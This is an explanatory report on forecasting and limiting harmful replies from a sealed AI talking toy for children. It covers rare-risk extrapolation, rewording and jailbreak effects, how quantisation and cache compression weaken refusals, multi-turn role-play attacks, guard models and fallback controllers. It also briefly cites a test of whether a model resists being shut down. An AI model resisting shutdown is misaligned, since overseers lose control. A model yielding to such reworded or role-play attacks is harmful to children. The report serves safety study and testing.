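A risk estimate applies only to the exact wording tested, however precise it is, so a maker who has tested "Can I eat the sweets in the bathroom?" still knows little about "Are bathroom sweets yummy?" Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 reword 309 requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The rewordings often changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated risk was less than one in a million for a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for the riskiest rewording, which asked how to spread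 such beliefs "most potently". In a test of 100 of the requests, with 100 answers to each, Llama-3.1-8B answered 11% harmfully in the original wording and 61% in the riskiest one.

### Forecasting from the riskiest test questions

No test list can contain everything that children will say, so the maker also has to estimate the risk from questions that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to do this. If users ask *n* questions once each, with per-query risks *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the probability of at least one harmful answer is

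1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The chance of at least one harmful answer during a deployment can be high even if no single question is likely to draw one. Much of the total risk often comes from the few riskiest questions, and a large deployment will include riskier questions than a small test. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how the risk from the single riskiest question grows with the number of questions.

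The researchers convert each per-query risk *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest scores will lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. On this line, if the highest risk is written as a power of ten, its exponent moves closer to zero by the same fraction with every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

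Suppose, for example, that the riskiest question in a hundred has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in a thousand 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest question in 100,000 will have a risk of about one in 2,400, and the riskiest in a billion about one in 12. Children would then eventually ask the toy a question that it answers harmfully about one time in 12, even though no question in the 1,000-question test had a risk above one in a million.

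Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For each topic, a model wrote 100,000 questions meant to draw out one piece of information. They measured how likely several of Anthropic's Claude models were to reply with a specific sentence containing that information. They then used a small group of questions to forecast the highest probability in a large group, and compared the forecast with the true value.

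When forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes tested, only 72% of forecasts of the highest risk were that close, and 34% were too low, which is the more dangerous error. The average miss was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts missed by no more than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of 3,000. Such forecasts are therefore usually informative, but the maker can't tell in advance which ones are useless.

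A fixed sentence is also a narrow target, because a model can reveal the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per question and searched them for a keyword. Their estimates were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but these risks were large enough to show up in a few hundred samples, which leaves less room for big errors.

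This method has two limits for the maker of a sealed toy. The test questions have to come from the same distribution as the questions in real use, and Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when they don't. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a forecast from a test of 1,000 questions to the toy's 2.92 billion exchanges would span about six and a half.

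To extrapolate by no more than three orders of magnitude, the maker would need 2.9 million real exchanges, or about a month of use by 2,400 children with a trial version. Estimating the risk of each exchange from 500 samples would take about 1.5 billion replies. A large company could generate that many, but its forecast would still extend beyond the range that the experiments covered. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries because that is only a little further on a logarithmic plot.

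### Why the line can break

Later work gives reason to doubt that it will hold. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. The risk was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a line based on 250 prompts understated the highest risk among 2,050 others by a factor of about 60, even though the extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude.

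They trace such failures partly to rare kinds of input. A line fitted to test scores describes only the kinds of question that were in the test. In Schwarzer and Niekum's game, models had to keep a password secret, and the most effective attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Similarly, if the bathroom cabinet came up in one in 10,000 of the toy's exchanges, it would be absent from about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 questions, and a line fitted to the other questions would not account for it.

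Schwarzer and Niekum also proved that two distributions can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme risks. The maker therefore needs to show more than a close match between the mix of questions in a trial and the mix in real use. Forecasts can also be too high. They overestimated an automatic toxicity score for WildChat, apparently because the score has a maximum and the forecast line continues beyond it.

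Angell and colleagues report more encouraging results. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests and used the risks in 30% of them to predict the chance of a very risky wording among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request had some in both parts and the test set was not missing any kind of question. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis would also imply good forecasts under these conditions.

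The researchers reduced the forecast's error by changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to make the error smaller. In the password game, this cut the squared error about 60-fold and also lowered the highest risk. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The approach suits a sealed device fairly well, since all the work happens before release and the trained models had at most eight billion weights. But they tested it only on the kinds of input they had trained on, and it offers little protection against a subject the maker never thought of.

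Other researchers have worked on estimating rare outputs, but they have not repeated the original forecasting experiment. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a different sampling method on a small model trained on simple children's stories. That model sounds close to what a toy might use, but they measured how readable its output was, not whether it was harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents another way to estimate per-query risks, which could be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. An exact replication is unlikely because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, it would mean releasing material that others could misuse.

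### Replaying real conversations

A company that already has a similar product in use can test a new model on real users' questions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies and compared the results with the rates after the new model's release.

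Over three releases, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low: 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, against an actual 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the test system and the live one, and much less to changes in what users asked. (A toy maker has a similar problem if the model on the test computer differs from the compressed one in the toy.)

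On average, though, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It was more useful when the rate of a misbehaviour had changed noticeably. A company making its first sealed toy has no old conversations to replay and no earlier rate to use instead.

Substitute data can help to some extent. Replaying WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of recent ones raised the average error only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But WildChat also contains conversations typed to ChatGPT, and its users are much more like those of 2026 than like a five-year-old talking to a plush rabbit. The error would probably increase far more for a toy maker who relied on such data.

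Williams and colleagues note that even a replay of one million real conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million. At a rate of one failure in ten million exchanges, the fleet of toys would produce 292 failures.

### What fixed decoding would change

The maker of a sealed toy can remove sampling randomness by building in greedy decoding. The same model on the same chip should then always give the same reply to the same input. None of these experiments involved a sealed device, so their implications for one are inferred.

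With greedy decoding, every exact input has a per-query risk of either 0 or 1. One test of an input on the build that ships shows whether the reply will be harmful on all 100,000 toys for as long as they last, so the maker can spend the whole test budget on different inputs. The wording that drew a harmful reply once in 10,000 sampled tries would most likely draw none, instead of 29 over the fleet's life. But if its greedy answer were harmful, children would hear that answer all 292,000 times they used the wording. Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answer was harmful for five of the 313 requests.

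Greedy decoding also means that a child can't get a harmful answer by repeating the same question. Rewording it can still produce one, and children often try other words when a toy doesn't give them what they want. Even the same words can produce a different input, because the toy's speech recogniser may transcribe them differently when the television is on, and because the input includes everything said earlier in the conversation. Testers can check a question asked right after the toy is switched on, but there are far too many possible conversations to check it after each one.

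*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used greedy decoding throughout, so all the variation in its results came from the prompts. It still found rare extreme behaviour in all 12 models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behaviour consisted of extremely long answers and, in the ten open-weight models, endless repetition. This was mostly harmless, and in a toy it would be more likely to drain the battery than to hurt anyone.

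Eshra and colleagues' method finds rare cases in stages. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, makes small changes to them to find others whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of three stages keeps the most extreme tenth, the remaining prompts represent the most extreme one in 1,000 of the original distribution. As few as 200 test answers were enough for an estimate. However, the prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers warn against reading the probabilities as rates in real use. A toy maker would need to start with prompts closer to children's speech.

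Testers can still forecast failures when a model chooses its answers without randomness, because they can calculate how much probability it gives to a harmful answer and so see how close it is to giving one. In a similar experiment, Jones and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, such as whether to resist being shut down, under about 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. They counted a set of instructions as a failure if the model gave the bad answer a probability of more than half, in which case greedy decoding would choose it. Using test sets with no failures, they forecast how often failures would occur, and missed by a factor of about 11 on average. A toy's open-ended replies have no such clear threshold, so forecasts for them would probably be less accurate.

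The maker may not want greedy decoding anyway, because a toy that tells the same story whenever a child switches it on and asks for one will soon bore most children. The maker could use random sampling for stories and greedy decoding for everything else, but testers would then have to ask for each kind of story thousands of times.

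## Experiments on the exact build that ships

Greedy decoding lets a maker settle a question with a single test, but the result holds only for the build tested. The maker of a talking toy would probably take a published model, fine-tune it to speak as a rabbit character, quantise it to fit the chip and put a speech recogniser in front of it. Each step can change what the toy says. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) describes experiments that uncovered faults that would each have disabled a child-safety feature. The experiments suggest that evaluators cannot assume that a model receives the input they sent, or that the model running is the one they tested.

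### Quantisation can change refusals in either direction

Rounding a model's weights to four bits leaves each weight with one of 16 values. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit and original versions of three chat models with three to four billion weights each. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts. The other used 562 harmful requests and supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to see whether the model would continue it or refuse.

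The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style (about 15%, up from 9.5%), so it was no better at recognising harm. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued more of the harmful replies. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) had five linguists label a larger model's answers to 1,067 risky questions. Quantizing the model to four bits made almost no difference, but two-bit quantization nearly doubled the number of unsafe answers and produced much more gibberish.

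| Study | Model | Measure | Original | Quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | 45.0% | 34.8% (4 bits) |
| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful replies continued | 18.0% | 24.2% (4 bits) |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Unsafe answers | 7.4% | 7.8% (4 bits), 13.5% (2 bits) |

The Qwen figures come from a judge model, which missed many replies that Kaya counted as harmful when reading them. The increase was 19 points by Kaya's labels instead of six, though with a wide margin of error. Many of the disagreements were over replies that hit the length limit just as the model began to comply. A toy's replies are short too, so its maker would have to decide how to count replies that are cut off at that point.

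The reassuring 4-bit result for Llama-3.1-8B depends on the quantisation method used, QUIK. In a wider comparison that used a model as judge, QUIK kept the share of safe answers at 93%, while another 4-bit method reduced it to 84%. On Mistral-7B, QUIK was the worst of three methods and cut the share of safe answers from 85% to 76%.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models, each in up to eight quantised formats, and found much larger losses. Two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, cut Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate on harmful requests by 62 and 68 percentage points, yet the model's score on a standard measure of text quality rose by eight points in both cases. A maker that checked only text quality would have approved both builds. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds refused harmful requests at least ten points less often while their quality score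 held steady or improved. Formats with five or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than three points.

The two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused over 20 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant change, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied with jailbreaks about five percentage points less often. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, which may explain the difference, but the builds also contained different rounding errors. Both studies are single-author preprints, so the exact figures may be unreliable. The studies agree that Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, changed refusals little.

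### Why one build's results don't predict another's

Kaya tested whether any equally large change to the weights would have the same effect as quantisation. If *W* is a matrix of original weights and *E* is the error that rounding adds, the quantised model uses *W* + *E*. Kaya built versions that added shuffled or random errors as large as *E* to *W*, and others that added −*E*, ½*E* or 2*E*.

The shuffled and random errors raised compliance in some versions and lowered it in others, with almost no effect on average. Reversing the real error appeared to reverse its effect, and larger amounts of it had larger effects. The change in behaviour therefore depends on the pattern of rounding errors, which differs between builds, as well as on the number of bits. With half the real error, Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points, although the standard measure of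 lost capability had barely changed.

Kaya's 8-bit builds preserved the overall rates much better, and none shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests. But 65% to 93% of their replies to the 562 harmful requests differed in wording from the original's, and for 3% to 10% of the requests the reply changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. The changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. They would be rarer with ordinary questions, since a reply that has already begun to comply is close to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Even so, a maker that approved particular answers on the original model would have to check them again on the 8-bit one.

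Storing the toy's weights in eight bits instead of four would double the memory they need. A maker that has to use four bits has little basis for predicting how the model will behave. There is even less evidence about unusual formats, such as the mix of three and six bits in Taalas's chip.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on new material made them less safe, while fine-tuning them on answers they had written themselves did much less damage. A toy maker's scripts for a cheerful rabbit would count as new material. Sampling more randomly also made the Llama-based models more harmful, but not the Mistral-based ones, so tests need to use the toy's own settings as well as its weights.

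### Small models are not consistently less safe

A cheap toy needs a model that is small as well as compressed, and the evidence on how size affects safety is contradictory. In *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which covers programming tasks, larger open models gave fewer harmful responses. This may be because companies that can train large models also have more money for safety training.

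*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite trend within Google's Gemma-3 family. The 1-billion-weight version gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of prompts, compared with 8.6% for the 4-billion version, 15.6% for the 12-billion version and 14.5% for the 27-billion version. In one example, the smallest model refused to help someone manipulate a colleague, while the largest gave a disclaimer and then detailed instructions. *Phare* (2025) found no general pattern. Small models from some companies resisted harmful requests less well than the same company's large models, while those from other companies did equally well or better.

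Models of about the same size can also differ greatly. *SafeTune* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 0.8B gave harmful responses to 74.5% of 137 leading prompts and Gemma3 1B to 54.0%, while Llama3.2 1B gave few, often because it declined to answer. Results also depend on the test. Gemma3 1B scored 6.2% on another set of prompts. Llama3.2 1B was tested with three answers per prompt in *SafeTune*, but it gave a harmful answer to almost every request when researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. A maker therefore can't infer a toy's failure rate from its model's size or from a published score.

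These studies mostly measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. A toy also has to give the right answer when a child has swallowed something, and a refusal that doesn't send the child to an adult could be harmful. Kaya's Llama build would look safer on a jailbreak test alone, even though it refused some legitimate questions more often.

### What the toy hears

Typed tests skip the speech recogniser. *Benchmarking Training Paradigms, Dataset Composition, and Model Scaling for Child ASR* (Ying, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately recognisers transcribe children of different ages, using word error rate. This is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken, so it can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

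The large version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had a word error rate of 43.9% for children aged four to seven and 13.4% for those aged eight to ten. A different recogniser, fine-tuned on children's speech, reached 9.0% for the youngest group. But its training recordings came from the same collections as the test recordings, so it would probably do worse in a home.

Suppose a child says "I swallowed a battery" and the toy needs to recognize "swallowed" and "battery". If each word had a 43.9% chance of error, the toy would recognize both only 31% of the time, compared with 83% if the chance were 9.0%. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster and some are added words. After a recognition error, the language model receives a reworded question, which may be much riskier than the original.

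The toy's hardware also limits how good its recogniser can be. In *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children*, Dutta, Chandupatla and Hansen (2025) ran several versions of the Whisper recogniser on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The smallest English version had a word error rate of 28.0% for children aged eight to eleven. Fine-tuning reduced this to 15.9%, but compressing the fine-tuned version raised it to 19.3%. A version about six times the size achieved 13.0%, but it took longer to transcribe each recording than the recording lasted, and it heated the processor until the computer slowed down. A toy for five-year-olds would probably have higher error rates on the same hardware.

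Noise and distance make recognition harder. Dutta and colleagues replayed three recordings through a speaker about a metre and a half from the Pi's microphone. The microphone also picked up the system's own noise, and in one case the audio was poor enough to increase the errors. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports word error rates of 21% to 111% for children recorded at home, with the worst results for the youngest, and 30% to 37% for adults in the same recordings. Whisper also tended to transcribe nonexistent speech in long recordings that included stretches when nobody was talking, so a toy could respond to something no child had said.

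Speech recognition can be much worse for children who speak other languages. On the recordings in *Arabic Little STT* (2025), the smallest Whisper model had a word error rate of 415% and a much larger one 66%. This is only indirect evidence of how a regional accent might affect recognition, but it suggests that a small recogniser copes less well with speech unlike its training data. The gap between small and large models may also be wider on dangerous subjects. In *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small Whisper model made up to nearly three times as many errors as a large one on unsafe passages of conversation.

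When systems recognize the words correctly, a change of voice matters much less. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that models refused harmful requests about as often in clean speech as in text. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses varied by at most 3.8 points across five synthetic voices, some of them children's. But synthetic children's voices lack the mumbling, half-spoken words and background television noise of real use, so tests with them would miss most of the recognition problem.

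A toy that converts speech to text and works only from the text loses the tone of voice, so it could miss that a child is crying. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compared systems that received a speaker's audio with the same systems working from their own transcripts. Using the audio reduced the rate of unsafe actions by 12 percentage points.

### Long conversations

Testers of shop-bought toys have seen safeguards fail as conversations went on. In the laboratory tests in *VoxSafeBench*, all the open models refused over 91% of harmful requests when nobody tried to get round their safeguards. Attacks spread over several turns, such as role play, pushed refusals below 15% for most models.

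These were deliberate attacks, so the figure is not an estimate of how much a toy would drift in ordinary play. Still, role play is normal for a five-year-old, and a child who wants the rabbit to be a pirate may repeat the request 20 times. The maker would have to measure the effect of this kind of play separately.

The toy's memory may also affect long conversations. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows as the conversation continues. Compressing this cache lets a cheap device hold a longer conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 65.3% of harmful requests with an uncompressed cache, 65.0% with a 4-bit cache and 34.7% with a 2-bit cache. Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4% with a 2-bit cache.

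As with quantised weights, a stable average can hide changes to individual answers. With a four-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate rose from 37.5% to 38.4%, but the model complied with 15.8% of the requests it had previously refused. Testing only the weights would miss this effect, because the cache's format is part of the toy's software.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

A sealed toy's answers can become wrong even if the toy doesn't change. An emergency number may change, doctors may revise first-aid advice, or a manufacturer may recall a product that the toy still describes as safe. The formula for clean test runs assumes a constant failure rate, so it doesn't account for these changes.

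Suppose children ask for an emergency number once in 100,000 exchanges, and the toy always gives the number that was correct when it went on sale. The fleet will answer the question 29,200 times. If the number changes halfway through the toys' lives, about 14,600 of those answers will be wrong, even though the toy passed every test before release.

The model is already old when the toy reaches a shop. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 19 months before Taalas unveiled its chip containing the model. If a toy had the same delay and was then used for two years, its model would be more than three and a half years old by the end, and its training data would be even older.

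A maker could estimate how outdated the safety answers will become by comparing those of a model of about that age with current advice. It could also choose answers that will stay useful for longer, such as "Tell a grown-up now" rather than a telephone number or instructions for treating a burn. The invented toy has no connection for checking the date, so it can't reliably warn a child that its information is old.

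### Tampering by owners

A buyer can study a sealed device for as long as they like without the maker noticing. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of AI models stored on phones, explains that such models leave the developer's control and that existing defences protect them only partially. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about a third of the research on attacks concerned inputs designed to make a model go wrong, but none of the papers on defences addressed them. Phones differ from toys, and weights built into a chip are harder to alter than a file. But anyone can still look for weaknesses by talking to the toy, and a weakness found in one unit will work in all 100,000.

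### Tests to repeat on the final build

Running every test on actual toys would take too long. At ten seconds per exchange, 100 toys could complete 300,000 exchanges in just over eight hours, but 8.8 billion would take them about 28 years. The maker therefore needs a copy of the final software that runs on faster machines, and evidence that the copy behaves like the toy. With greedy decoding, the maker could send the same inputs to both and compare the replies. If 3,000 representative inputs produced identical replies, then by the same 3/*n* rule, probably fewer than one in 1,000 replies would differ.

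The results above justify repeating these tests on the final build:

- The long clean run, using the final weights, standing instructions, memory format and sampling settings. Exchanges with earlier builds should not count towards the total.
- A comparison with the original model on the same prompts, including harmless questions and requests for urgent help, to find answers that have become worse and refusals that have become unnecessary.
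- Recordings of children of the intended ages and accents, played to the toy's own microphone from across a room, with and without a television on. Testers should also leave the toy running while nobody speaks to it.
- Conversations long enough to fill the toy's memory, with the same safety questions at the beginning, middle and end. Some should involve persistent role play, and some should take place when the toy is hot.
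- A review of every scripted or frequently given safety answer that contains a telephone number, product name or medical instruction, to decide whether the toy should give it at all.
- Attempts by outside testers to defeat the safeguards, with several weeks of access to the finished toy.

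## Fallback behaviour and what can be proved about it

Even thorough tests on the final build will miss some harmful replies, so a sealed toy also needs something that limits the damage while a child is using it. In many products the last layer of protection is a person, such as a pilot who takes the controls or a moderator who closes an account. Nobody can do this for a sealed toy, except perhaps a parent who happens to be listening. The lack of such a person is also a problem under laws that require human oversight. The protection therefore has to be inside the toy, and the maker has to show before sale that it works.

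### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a standard way for control engineers to use a component they can't verify. A complex controller normally runs the system, a simple one serves as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running. Aviation engineers call the same approach run-time assurance. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) pairs a learned controller, which performs well and adapts, with a conventional one that guarantees safety but may perform worse.

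The safety argument relies only on the simple controller, the monitor and the switch between the two controllers. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor computes which states the complex controller could bring the system to before the next check. If any of them is outside the recoverable region, the simple controller takes over immediately. This keeps the system safe however badly the complex controller behaves.

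Take a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. Suppose its top speed is 10 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

*v*²/2*a* = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone can fly one more metre between checks. The monitor must therefore intervene 11 metres from the boundary, plus an allowance for navigation errors.

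Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, use a drone of this kind as an example of an AI system that engineers can assure without trusting the AI. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it round. They note that F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, endorses the approach. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as fundamental to Simplex that the simple controller doesn't have to do the complex one's job. The simple controller only has to keep the system safe. Likewise, a toy's fallback doesn't have to make interesting conversation.

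A conversation with the toy has no equivalent of the distance to the boundary. A circuit that limits the speaker's loudness needs no AI, and engineers can verify it completely. A guard that decides whether a reply is harmful has to understand language, so it needs AI, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can give strong assurance for such a guard. They find the same dilemma in self-driving cars, where guards without AI are crude and may do little except brake hard, while guards that perceive enough to intervene gently depend on AI. A crude guard for the toy would allow only recorded phrases, which would leave little reason to include a language model.

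They propose using layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system acts if the others fail. The limitation system's main benefit is fewer shutdowns. In a toy, a guard model could deal with most bad replies, while a simple verified controller could limit how loudly and for how long the toy talks and decide what happens after repeated alarms. However, this controller would not recognise a harmful sentence that the guard had missed, so it would not be a full backup like the reactor's shutdown system.

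### Detecting, switching, holding and recovering

Detection has to happen before the child hears the reply. A chatbot can delete an answer from the screen after a filter flags it, but a toy can't take back speech. It has to hold each sentence until the guard has checked it, which adds a pause.

The guard also needs accurate input. If the speech recogniser turns "I swallowed a battery" into "I followed a battery", a guard that reads the same transcript will let a cheerful reply through. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to guards in self-driving cars that rely on the main system's picture of the road, because if the main system misses a pedestrian, the guard will too. A second recogniser would help if it made different mistakes, but it would need memory that a cheap toy may not have.

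A guard that checks each exchange separately can miss a danger that builds up. For example, a child might mention a tummy ache, then feeling sleepy, then an empty bottle, and no single sentence would be alarming. An Uber self-driving car failed in a similar way in Arizona in 2018, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other", and never established where she was heading.

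Switching to the fallback should not depend on the guard working. The speaker should stay off until the guard approves a reply, because if it plays everything the guard doesn't block, a crashed guard lets every reply through. With the speaker off by default, a crash produces silence, and a separate timer can start the fallback if the guard returns no result within, say, two seconds.

The toy then has to stay in a safe state. A train that fails safely stops, and staff take it out of service. Some medical devices decline to give a result when they can't rely on an image, and the patient can then see a doctor. A toy has no staff or doctor to take over, so its safe state must remain safe until the battery runs out. Recorded phrases could be a safe state if each were harmless after anything a child might have said. "That sounds like fun!" fails this test because the child might have just described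 something dangerous.

The lack of a person matters most during recovery. An engineer would find out what went wrong before restarting the system, but the toy can only follow a rule. If it resumes normally at the next exchange, a child who has found a way round the safeguards can keep using it. Suppose instead that the toy switches permanently to recorded phrases after three alarms in one day. If the guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, independently of one another, a toy with 40 exchanges a day has a 0.75% chance of three or more false alarms each day. About 750 of the 100,000 toys would be locked into recorded phrases on the first day, and more than 99% within two years. A lock that lasts only until somebody switches the toy off and on again would interrupt a bad conversation without ruining the product.

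### What a toy can fall back on

Most of the protections available to a toy have one part that the maker can check completely and another that it can't.

| Protection | What the maker can check completely | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies | Every word the toy can say | A reply may not suit the situation |
| Restricted topics | The list of topics | Software still has to recognise the topic |
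| Guard model | That nothing plays without its approval | Its judgement |
| Session limit | The timer | Harm can happen in the first minute |
| Physical off switch | That it cuts the power | Somebody has to use it |
| Self-test | Memory and basic electronics | Misses faults in the design |
| End-of-life date | The timer or counter | Does nothing until then |

Restricting the toy to animals, counting and stories would make its hazards easier to predict. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the circumstances in which a system may operate. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the system must then detect when it is outside that domain. A child can get from animals to medicine in one question, by asking whether the dog's tablets are sweets.

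If a session limit clears the toy's memory after 20 exchanges, testers don't have to examine longer conversations, and persistent role play has less time to weaken the safeguards. The off switch should physically disconnect the battery, because a button that relies on software to shut the toy down may not work when the software has crashed.

The sealed ten-year smoke alarm is a good precedent for self-tests and end-of-life dates. The owner can't replace its battery, and fire-safety codes commonly call for a new alarm ten years after manufacture. Pressing a button tests the electronics and the horn. The alarm can't report a fault to its maker, but it chirps to alert people at home when its battery runs low and, on many models, when it reaches the end of its life.

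The comparison with smoke alarms works better for end-of-life dates than for self-tests. Smoke alarms often fail because of age, dust or a flat battery, and a test can reveal some of these problems, but a toy's harmful answers are present from the first day. At each start, the toy could check its stored weights for damage and, with greedy decoding, put a few stored questions to the model and compare the replies with the expected ones. This would catch failing memory but not bad first-aid advice, because the toy would be giving the same answer it gave in the factory.

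An end-of-life date limits exposure. The figure of 2.92 billion exchanges is based on each toy lasting two years. If half the toys passed to younger siblings and stayed in use for another two years, exposure would rise to 4.38 billion exchanges, and the expected number of harmful replies would rise by half. A built-in end date prevents this and limits how outdated the answers can become. It is the only measure in the table that eventually ends a fault in every unit even if nobody notices the fault.

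But the toy needs a way to measure the two years. A counter of exchanges is cheap, but it stops when the toy is left in a cupboard, while the toy's information keeps going out of date. A clock needs constant power, often from a button cell, which is one of the most dangerous things a small child can swallow. The maker could use both a counter and a printed date, although parents may not read the label.

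### How often guard models are wrong

*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) presents a guard that runs on a device with an ordinary processor and an NPU, a chip designed for neural-network calculations. In its developers' own test, on 607 new examples from the field they had tuned it for, it missed six of 369 violations and wrongly blocked one of 238 harmless items. With so few harmless items, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2% at 95% confidence. An untuned model did far worse on the same examples. Conventional machine learning, without a language model, wrongly blocked 5.9% of harmless items and missed 3.5% of violations on a slightly larger version of the test, so it might be a reasonable choice for a toy with little memory.

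A guard's results in its own field don't reliably predict its results in others. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3-8B, a widely used guard from Meta, missed 15% of a curated set of violations and 46% of attacks that tried to make AI agents misuse their tools. Its false-alarm rates were similar in the two tests.

| Guard and test | Harmful items missed | Harmless items blocked | False alarms a day at 40 exchanges |
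|---|---|---|---|
| COGNIT-Guard, own field | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Untuned model, same test | 15.4% | 35.7% | 14 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, curated violations | 15% | 9% | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B, attacks on AI agents | 46% | 10% | 4 |

The figures in the last column are right only if children's talk triggers false alarms as often as the test items did. The real rate would probably be lower, because guard tests tend to include harmless items that look suspicious. None of the tests used conversations between children and toys.

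The choice of test can also hide false alarms. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3-8B's scores range from 54 to 99.5 out of 100. It scores highest on SimpleSafetyTests, which contains only harmful requests, so a guard could get a perfect score by blocking everything. It scores lowest on ToxicChat, which consists of real messages to a chatbot, most of them harmless. An even larger share of a toy's conversations would be harmless.

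Guards with similar overall scores can also differ greatly in how often they raise false alarms. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, report that their four-billion-weight guard flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts as the strongest open guard, although the two were within one point on F1, a score lowered by both missed violations and false alarms. Their company is promoting the guard, so an independent test would be more convincing.

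### What a guard adds to safety

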